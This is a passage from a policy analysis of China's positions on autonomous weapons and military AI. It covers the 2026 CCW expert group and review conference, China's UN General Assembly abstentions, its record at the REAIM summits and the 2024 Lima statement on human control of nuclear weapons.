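Second, China wanted the text to say that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. This would remove the radar-hunting drone from the discussion, since its designers could say they built it to destroy equipment. Switzerland objected to "designed to" because it shifts attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for. The chair was also reluctant to accept the phrase. But the blinding laser protocol, China's favourite precedent, similarly applies to lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

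Several other states also wanted the definition to refer to lethality. The United States and India asked to add the words "with lethal force", and Russia wanted the definition to require a person's death. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by a disarmament group that follows the talks, had already listed Israel, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal". The demand is therefore no more a sign of recklessness in China than in these other states.

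The GGE was not eager to regulate how states make the weapons either. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September 2026, the chair removed a paragraph that Austria said had covered manufacturing, among other issues. He explained that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

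The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China welcomed the report and supported the "continuous development of rules". It wanted the review conference to agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate", and did not mention a ban or a treaty.

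By then China no longer stood out among the major powers as a supporter of new law. Belgium, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden had all opposed new law in 2018. On 31 August 2026, Brazil said on behalf of 39 parties, including these five, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, though not necessarily a binding one. China did not join them. Its position, which had seemed fairly bold in 2018, had changed less than theirs and now seemed cautious.

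China did compromise somewhat. The report it accepted requires "human judgment" as well as control over LAWS, to ensure that their use complies with the law. "Human judgment" was one of the two terms China had rejected as too vague ten years earlier.

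## China's votes at the UN and the 2026 weapons review conference

China first backed a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2016, yet it has abstained every time the UN General Assembly has voted on the subject. The abstentions could mean that China never wanted a treaty, that it wants to negotiate one somewhere else, or that it dislikes particular resolutions.

### Four abstentions and a probable yes

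All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's disarmament resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again in December. The table gives the Assembly's totals, except for October 2026, where it gives the committee's because the full Assembly had not yet voted.

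| Vote | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | A report by the UN Secretary-General | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Completion of the CCW's draft elements, with a view to negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
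| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 | 5 | 9 | Abstained |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | Informal exchanges in Geneva | 167 | 5 | 5 | Almost certainly in favour |

The requests have grown steadily. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the first resolution led to an August 2024 report based on submissions from more than 73 countries, and that the second opened the discussion to every UN member and to campaigners and scientists. The second did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. By October 2026 the committee was calling for negotiations outright, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

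Support hardly changed as the resolutions requested more. In the First Committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2024, 161 did, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and in 2026, 163 did.

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the last two resolutions. China abstained both times, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia. Argentina, Nicaragua, Poland and Turkey also abstained in 2025. Governments this different probably abstained for different reasons, so the list of abstainers is weak evidence of China's reasons.

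China's recorded abstention in 2025 is much more reliable than a note in the UN library's catalogue that seems to contradict it. The catalogue entry for the resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), names China among twelve "additional sponsors", and sponsors normally vote for a resolution. But the twelve also include Russia, which voted against the resolution, and Nicaragua, which abstained. The note also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, while the vote took place at the 52nd. Somebody probably attached the note to the wrong resolution.

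China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025, but it almost certainly voted for that year's resolution on military AI in general. This resolution arranged for states to discuss a report by the Secretary-General, including its proposals for new norms. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the five states that opposed the resolution (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi) and the five that abstained. China is on neither list, so it either voted yes or did not vote. Its delegates were present and voting at that meeting, where they also opposed a resolution on nuclear disarmament, so they are very unlikely to have missed this vote.

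This vote put China on the opposite side from Washington, but it cost China very little, because the resolution only arranged more discussion.

China does not appear to have published a reason for its abstention in October 2026. Its general policy is the closest thing to an explanation. In October 2024, shortly before that year's committee vote, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and said that such weapons should remain under human control. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", a view close to Kania's in 2018. China has had four chances to explain its votes clearly, which would have removed some of that ambiguity.

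### What the expert group agreed in September

The CCW's expert group, the GGE, spent three years drafting elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply to it, and require human judgment and control, specifying how people should exercise them. They also cover accountability and ways to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life. According to the group's chair, quoted in a machine-generated UN transcript, these last measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects.

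The group removed much from the text to reach this result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentions design and development, or ethical considerations. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and refers only to the laws of war instead of international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the changes.

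The loss of predictability and explainability matters most for control, since a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do or explain what it did may soon be unable to control it. The requirement to understand likely effects keeps part of this idea. Dropping design and development also moved the elements closer to the ban China described in 2018, which covered only use.

That suited China, but Human Rights Watch does not mention China among the states that insisted on the changes. China's acceptance of the final report does not show that it wanted them either, since Austria accepted the same report while complaining that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

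China was closer to the majority than the United States on the term "human control". Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation rejected the term at the group's March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that the American wording was too weak. China had used "human control" in its own 2022 paper, though it has never said precisely how much control it means.

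### Where China stood before the conference

The CCW's parties met the following week to prepare for the Seventh Review Conference, which would decide what to do with the elements. China, speaking first in the general debate, warned that armed forces were already using AI extensively, supported "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies", and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work" on autonomous weapons, according to another United Nations transcript. It did not ask for a binding instrument in this speech or in its shorter statement the next day.

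Other governments were more direct. New Zealand wanted to move from deliberating to negotiating binding rules, and Sri Lanka wanted an explicit mandate for a binding instrument. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. France was more cautious and wanted a mandate "to discuss a future instrument".

Russia took the opposite view. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons had "big advantages", including for compliance with the laws of war. He also wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep control of them.

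China was therefore more open to new rules than Russia, but it asked for less than New Zealand, Sri Lanka or Austria. Both China and Russia wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, which the forum's consensus rule already required. A diplomat could use that phrase to prepare for either a compromise or a veto.

### The November conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 but could not adopt an agenda, because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Delegates held most of the week's talks informally and in private.

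Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The News International's *'Killer robots'* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules soon.

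The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The parties told a new expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", as the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

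The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but any of the 128 can still block it and it may impose no obligations.

Most reports blame Russia for the lack of a result. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, according to NTV's *BM'deki "katil robotlar" zirvesinden sonuç çıkmadı* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that nobody was innocent and that other countries stood behind Russia. He did not name them, so his remark is not evidence against China in particular.

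The available lists of other opponents disagree, but none of them includes China:

- The News International names the United States and Israel alongside Russia.
- Vzglyad's *ООН отложила переговоры о регулировании боевых роботов с ИИ до 2028 года* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Politico report, cites European Union diplomats who added Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey.
- Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, also adds France and Germany, which favoured a non-binding agreement.

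The most direct claim about China's position that week comes from the same Guardian report. The Romanian summary and one by RBC-Ukraine both list China and Iran, along with European and NATO states, among those that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. If this is right, China was more open to a treaty in November than its September statements suggested.

The claim needs caution, though, because neither summary makes clear whether China expressed support or only willingness. Both summaries also seem inconsistent. They list Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, all NATO members, as opponents of binding law, but a CCW protocol binds the states that join it. Either those four were exceptions within NATO or someone was using "protocol" loosely.

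The public record contains almost nothing else about China. The closed sessions left no transcripts, and it is unclear whether Chinese delegates argued for "negotiate", accepted "elaborate" with relief, or said little. Antena 3 reported that the United States told the conference that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. This is an American account of a private conversation, and it does not include what Xi agreed to, if anything.

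The previous review conference, in December 2021, ended similarly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, and counted China, with the note "on use only", among 40 countries that had called for new law. So China escaped most of the blame at both conferences. But because Russia refused to give way, China never had to choose between accepting negotiations and stopping them itself. A government that privately opposed a treaty could have escaped blame just as easily by letting Russia block negotiations.

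### Why China abstains

If China abstains because it prefers the CCW, we would expect it to resist attempts to move the subject elsewhere but support resolutions that leave it with the CCW. The 2024 abstention fits this well, since that resolution opened a second forum in New York. The 2023 abstention fits reasonably well, because asking the Secretary-General for a report was a step in the same direction. The 2025 abstention is harder to explain, because that resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish their work, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) notes that it stressed the urgent need for the CCW to act. It also encouraged wider exchanges, which China may have objected to, but a government that only wanted to protect the CCW's role could have voted for it.

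China's probable yes vote on military AI is consistent with this explanation. The CCW deals with weapons, so a general discussion of military AI does not compete with it in the same way.

China's selfish reason to prefer the CCW is that it can block anything there. In the General Assembly, a majority could start treaty negotiations without China's consent. The resulting treaty would not bind China unless it joined, but the treaty might prohibit far more weapons than China's own definition covers, and China would then face criticism for using or exporting them. A more respectable reason is that the United States and Russia both belong to the CCW, and a treaty they ignored would do little to protect China from their weapons.

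The United States and Russia also prefer the CCW. In September the American delegate called it the "best and most credible forum", and the Russian delegate said discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Both countries voted against the last two resolutions, so a preference for the CCW cannot explain why China abstained on them instead of voting no.

If China were abstaining because of the wording, we would expect its vote to change when the wording did, but it has now abstained on four different texts. China probably did not object to the 2024 resolution's warnings about an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, because it had made some of the same arguments itself.

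China may instead object that all four resolutions lack something, such as agreement on which weapons they cover. It has long said that states should settle the definition before they negotiate. This is a plausible reason for abstaining in 2025 and 2026, when the resolutions were aimed at negotiations, but a poor one for abstaining on a request for a report, which might have helped states agree on a definition.

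If China instead mainly wants to protect its weapons programmes, it should avoid commitments that could limit them and resist most strongly where rules might become binding. Its four abstentions fit this explanation, but almost any vote would have. Because the resolutions are not binding, a government that cared only about its weapons and its reputation could have gained goodwill by voting yes in New York and still blocked the treaty in Geneva, so China gave up goodwill each time it abstained.

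China's conduct in Geneva is better evidence that it wants to protect its weapons. In August it asked the expert group for two changes that would have narrowed the definition of an autonomous weapon. China was reportedly willing to accept a protocol in November, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because it could count on Russia to block one.

China's preference for the CCW and its stated policy of supporting a treaty only "when the conditions are mature" together best explain its votes. The preference explains the first two abstentions. The policy explains the last two, since a yes vote would have endorsed negotiations that China considers premature and a no vote would have opposed a treaty it claims to want. China may insist on mature conditions because it wants time to develop its weapons, but the votes are not enough to confirm that.

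The votes are even weaker evidence of China's attitude to catastrophic risk. A government that strongly wanted limits on autonomous weapons would probably have voted for at least the mildest of these resolutions, so China's four abstentions are slight evidence that it sees no urgent need for limits. But a yes vote would not have shown much concern either, since more than 150 governments voted yes each time and most of them have few such weapons to give up. None of the resolutions on autonomous weapons would have required China to restrain its work on highly capable general AI.

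The new mandate may produce better evidence. By 2028 the expert group has to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so its members will have to say what they want. If Russia stopped objecting and China still supported a binding protocol that covered weapons the PLA wanted, China would be making a real sacrifice. If China instead said that conditions were still not mature, it would be much harder to believe that it had ever wanted a treaty.

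## China at the REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

China endorsed the document from the first REAIM summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023, but declined to endorse those from Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Because endorsing these non-binding texts commits a country to so little, China's refusals can look like a sign that it will accept no limits on military AI.

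### What endorsers agreed to

In The Hague, REAIM (2023) issued a Call to Action with 25 points, most of which begin with phrases such as "we recognise" or "we invite". Endorsers admitted that they could not fully foresee the effects of military AI. They promised to "work to ensure" that humans stay responsible for decisions, and they invited states to write national strategies and principles. They also recognized that adopting AI too slowly could bring "a military disadvantage" and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. A government racing to build military AI could have endorsed the document without contradicting its own policy.

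Critics complained at the time that the Call to Action did not address drones that kill without human intervention or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*). The complaint about escalation was slightly unfair, since the preamble lists it as a concern, but none of the 25 points proposes a specific way to prevent it.

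The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is more specific. Endorsers agreed that military personnel should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces, and that people should keep an appropriate degree of judgement and control over the use of force. They encouraged legal reviews and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information so that rivals are less likely to misread each other. They wanted controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, and the document includes a paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons. But they stressed that none of this should hamper research and development.

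Spain, the host in 2026, wanted to turn these principles into "effective and tangible measures" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Spain, *Summit 2026*). *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) therefore recommends that armed forces train operators before they use a system in the field, build testing into procurement, and keep audit trails and a way to report incidents. It says armed forces should consider assessing a system's risks before deploying it. It adds that governments might appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", exchange visits to facilities, and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis.

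The demands therefore became more detailed but remained non-binding. The drafters made the confidence-building measures voluntary, limited some of the sharing to what is "consistent with national security", and dropped the nuclear paragraph.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Main request to states | Discuss the risks and write national principles | Accept common principles and develop reviews and safeguards | Adopt particular practices in training, testing and record-keeping |
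| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| AGI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned once |
| Endorsing states | 57 by one count | 61 | 45 on the latest official list |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |

### The record of endorsements

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 endorsers of the Call to Action at The Hague, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* puts the total above 60 and also names China as a signatory. The Dutch government's list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), describes the endorsers only as countries that "underline the need" to put responsible AI higher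 on the political agenda.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 countries endorsed the Seoul summit's text. China sent a delegation and joined the ministerial dialogue but chose not to support the text, according to a South Korean press report, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal, but did not deny it.

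The number of states endorsing the A Coruña declaration grew after the summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 attending states had signed when the summit closed on 5 February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, puts the number at 40 by 26 February. The later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 states and does not include China or the United States.

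Waldersee also writes that around 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed the documents at the two earlier summits. This is true only of Seoul, since China endorsed the document at the first summit in The Hague.

### What China said in Seoul and A Coruña

China has not publicly explained either refusal. The day after the Seoul summit, a Chinese reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about China's participation. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, she answers that the delegation presented five principles: be prudent and responsible, develop AI for good, put people at the centre, govern in an agile way, and uphold multilateralism. She says these principles were well recognized by other parties, but does not mention the Blueprint.

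Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to A Coruña. The ministry's account of his statement presents the same five principles under the heading "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to the translation in the newsletter Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li said all countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", obey the laws of war, and keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. He said China would pursue military intelligentization according to its security needs, but would avoid an arms race and be transparent about its policy. The account does not explain why China declined the Pathways.

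Li's phrase had already appeared in the Government of China's Chinese-language submission to the UN of April 2025. The English version, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), translates it as "people-centered". In the submission, China says that humans must always bear final responsibility and must control the relevant weapons. It does not specify which weapons are relevant or how much control is enough.

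On paper, Li's demand for human control "always" is stricter than the Pathways, whose endorsers agreed only that AI systems that help people make decisions should not replace human judgement, and that the degree of human involvement should suit the circumstances. So the strictness of the summit's wording on human control was probably not why China refused to endorse it. The Pathways goes further than Li on practical measures. A foreign government could at least ask whether China had trained its operators or set up incident reporting, but would struggle to establish whether China had abandoned an obsession.

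### The American declaration and the Chinese initiative

The United States and China have each promoted their own principles for military AI. The United States presented its non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it pledge to review the legality of new weapons, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles, and maintain safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

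China has not joined the declaration. In Geneva in 2022, it had proposed that people should be able to suspend any acceptable autonomous weapon at any time, so an objection to human shutdown controls is unlikely to explain its refusal. Joining would have meant accepting its main rival's leadership on the subject. At The Hague, according to Reuters, China recommended working through the UN instead.

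China put forward an alternative in October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. In the initiative's passage on military AI, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using it. The following month, China's defence ministry (2023) cited the initiative when a journalist asked about its position on military AI. Its spokesman, Wu Qian, said that China opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and wanted the relevant weapons to always remain under human control.

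Xi's initiative carries more authority than a statement by Li, and it covers research and development, which China had left out of the ban it described in 2018. But this passage only calls for governments to have a prudent attitude, which the PLA could claim to have while buying every weapon it wants. Supporting the initiative is therefore even weaker evidence of restraint than endorsing the Pathways, which recommends practices that a government might find inconvenient.

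### The reasons that others have supplied

Journalists and scholars have offered several explanations. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that China is wary of international agreements when it was not "the architect". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that some observers suspect China wants to put AI into its armed forces as fast as possible to compete with the United States. The foundation adds that China prefers UN-led frameworks to those it thinks the West dominates.

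Some Chinese writers had expressed this distrust before the first refusal. Commenting on the Hague summit in a Tsinghua University report, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) argued that developed countries, such as the United States and those in Europe, use "soft rules" to build their own advantage.

The most detailed account of why China declined comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper *Beijing Daily*, whose article Geopolitechs summarizes. Jin argues that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague and that the 2026 text could entrench Western technological dominance. He adds that China is catching up in military AI and needs "strategic space" to develop and deploy it. This is close to what China's critics suspect, which makes it striking in a Party newspaper. But Jin does not claim to be reporting what officials told him, so his article is only weak evidence of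 their reasons.

His reasons also conflict. He suggests that the document might constrain China unfairly, but also that it lacks practical force and was hardly worth signing. He also mentions military secrecy and the difficulty of verifying rules, although the Pathways provides for no inspections and lets states withhold sensitive information. When he explains the American refusal, he treats Washington's wish to keep its freedom to deploy AI as a strategy for preserving its lead, but he describes much the same wish in China as a matter of sovereignty.

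### Does refusing a cheap promise show much?

If nearly every government signs documents like these, whether or not it worries about military AI, an analyst can consistently treat China's endorsement in 2023 as very weak evidence of concern and its refusals as strong evidence of a lack of concern. For example, if 98% of concerned governments and 90% of unconcerned ones would sign (invented figures, like those in the earlier table), a refusal is five times as likely from an unconcerned government. A refusal would then lower an analyst's belief that China is concerned from 50% to about 17%, while the 2023 endorsement would have raised it from 50% to only about 52%.

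But concerned governments do not seem to sign the summit documents reliably. In The Hague, roughly three-quarters of the nations present signed, based on a Courthouse News report that 20 did not. In Seoul, 61 of 96 signed, or 64%. India and Israel were among those that declined. Even the latest Spanish list of signatories amounts to only 53% of the number of countries that attended in A Coruña.

That list is also a poor guide to which states want limits. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on it, though they may not all have attended. All three later proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons at the November 2026 conference in Geneva. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey are on the list, and European diplomats reportedly named all four as opponents of binding rules at the same conference.

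It might be more realistic to assume that 60% of concerned governments and 50% of unconcerned ones sign. A refusal then lowers the analyst's belief that China is concerned from 50% to about 44%, and an endorsement raises it to about 55%. The 2023 endorsement therefore counts in China's favour about as much as each refusal counts against it. With two refusals and one endorsement, the record would still count slightly against China if the refusals were independent. If both came from one decision to avoid REAIM documents, the record would be close to neutral.

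As with the UN votes, a government that cared only about its reputation could have signed and changed nothing. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Blueprint would achieve little unless states spent resources on carrying it out. China twice declined to sign, so it probably saw some disadvantage in signing.

The forum may be part of the reason China later refused to sign. China already preferred the UN in 2023 and still signed, so this preference alone cannot explain the later refusals. But by the Seoul summit China had its own initiative to promote, and since then the General Assembly has taken up military AI in general. RSIS points out that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's resolutions in 2024 and 2025. China made its submission under the first resolution and almost certainly voted for the second, and its disarmament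 ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at the UN exchanges of June 2026. China was therefore willing to discuss military AI at the UN on the initiative of the same two governments whose summit texts it had declined. This is good evidence that the forum mattered, though the UN resolutions also set lower expectations for states than the Pathways did.

Particular clauses might also have put China off. The Blueprint acknowledges the American declaration and has a paragraph on "irresponsible actors" that China could have read as support for export controls. Its nuclear paragraph is a less likely obstacle, since Xi agreed to much the same principle with President Biden in Lima two months later (RSIS 2025). But the Pathways contains none of these three passages, and China declined that too. Both documents mention human rights law and legal reviews of weapons, which the 2023 text does not. China may have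 disliked either reference, but it has never said so, and its own submission to the UN supports respect for human rights.

A third possibility is that China objected to the texts becoming more specific. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the suspicion that China wants to avoid constraints on the PLA. The PLA's ambitions cannot be the whole explanation, because Xi had already committed it to intelligentization in 2017, more than five years before China signed the Call to Action. But a government with the same ambitions throughout might well sign a vague text and refuse a more specific one.

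The United States signed in 2023 and 2024 but declined in 2026, as China did, so the refusal in A Coruña does not distinguish Beijing from Washington. They differed in Seoul in 2024, when the United States endorsed the Blueprint and China did not. South Korean officials said that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*. Endorsing it therefore required little new of the United States, whereas China would have had to accept principles close to a rival's.

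The Pathways is the only one of the three documents that mentions AGI. The opening plenary in A Coruña was on "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), Agentics, and Human Control", according to *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Endorsers agreed that AI might advance faster than methods for checking its safety, and that states should anticipate this. They did not agree to slow down, to keep any system out of military use, or to test specifically for loss of control. A government that feared superintelligence could therefore decline to endorse the Pathways without giving up any real protection against it.

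## Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to USIP, a peace research institute that the US Congress founded, China had never made such a statement before. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI.

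This statement bears more directly on catastrophic AI risk than China's positions on drones do. Leaders who sincerely fear that AI could start a nuclear war are worried about an AI catastrophe, whatever they think of superintelligence.

### Two accounts of the meeting

Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI, improve its safety and "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". *Reading between the lines*, a comparison by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds that the American account largely repeated the previous year's and that the sentence on nuclear weapons was the only notable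 development.

The official Chinese account, the Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words. It also mentions international cooperation and promoting AI "for good and for all", but it leaves out the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and has no sentence on developing military AI prudently.

These omissions are weak evidence that Beijing cared less about the dangers than Washington did. China had been asking countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI since Xi announced his governance initiative in October 2023, so it had no obvious reason to omit its own phrase. In the same Chinese account, Xi lists AI beside climate change as a global challenge that requires cooperation.

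The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, of the state news agency Xinhua, puts the nuclear commitment at the end of a sentence on AI governance, so it is clearer than in the English version that the commitment concerns AI. The Chinese wording can mean either that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should uphold a decision that people control the weapons' use. The official English translation and the White House both use the first meaning, so the ambiguity is probably accidental.

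### What the statement leaves out

The leaders promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that decision depends on a much larger system of nuclear command, control and communications. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* explains that this includes systems for monitoring events, planning, managing forces and carrying out orders. AI could do much of this work while a person still made the decision.

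Suppose software that monitors satellite images reports an incoming attack. Another program predicts which bases the missiles will hit and recommends launching before they land. The country's leader has ten minutes to decide and approves the launch. This decision was under human control in the sense both governments affirmed in Lima, although almost everything the leader knew came from machines.

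Even a very accurate warning system could produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system checks once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. It would produce about one false alarm every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and the system never misses one, only about one alarm in 500 is real. A leader who understood this would wait for confirmation from an independent source. But RSIS warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on an AI system's recommendations because the recommendations seem more objective than human judgement.

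An AI system's error rate would also be hard to establish. RSIS points out that there is little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore particular threats. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.

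Reliable warning is becoming more important for China. It long planned to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating, which gave its leaders time to find out what had happened. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch after it detects an attack but before the missiles land. Launching that quickly would leave its leaders much less time to discover that a warning was false.

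The statement also does not cover AI in conventional war, which could lead to nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns about countries using the same command networks for nuclear and conventional forces, as the Pentagon plans to do. If China attacked such a network to disrupt conventional operations, the United States might think China was trying to disable its nuclear forces.

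Neither government's account provides for verification or enforcement. Verification would be very difficult because nuclear command systems are among a country's most secret systems. An inspector might confirm that a person has to authorize a launch, but could not easily tell how much of that person's information came from AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would implement the agreement.

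### The earlier commitments and Chinese reluctance

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and to the software that advises a leader, at least where these are critical. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough.

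The nuclear paragraph in the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action uses the same formula, so endorsing it would have meant accepting more than Xi accepted in Lima. Despite the Lima agreement, the paragraph may therefore have been one of China's reasons for declining the Blueprint, since China might have wanted more freedom to use AI in early warning.

China seems to have hesitated before the Lima agreement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of "reported resistance" beforehand. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a journalist asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan replied that the two countries had not had this agreement when their leaders met at Woodside, California, a year earlier, and told journalists to "fill in the gaps".

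This suggests that Beijing became more willing to endorse the principle publicly, but not that it had ever wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Its officials may have agreed with the principle but not wanted to give Biden a nuclear agreement.

### The General Assembly's resolution

A year later, Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23). In it, states demanded human control and oversight of the whole command system. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems that use AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. They also asked those states to share information about the policies voluntarily, without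 harming their national security.

| | 2022 joint promise and Seoul text | Lima statement | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must control | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
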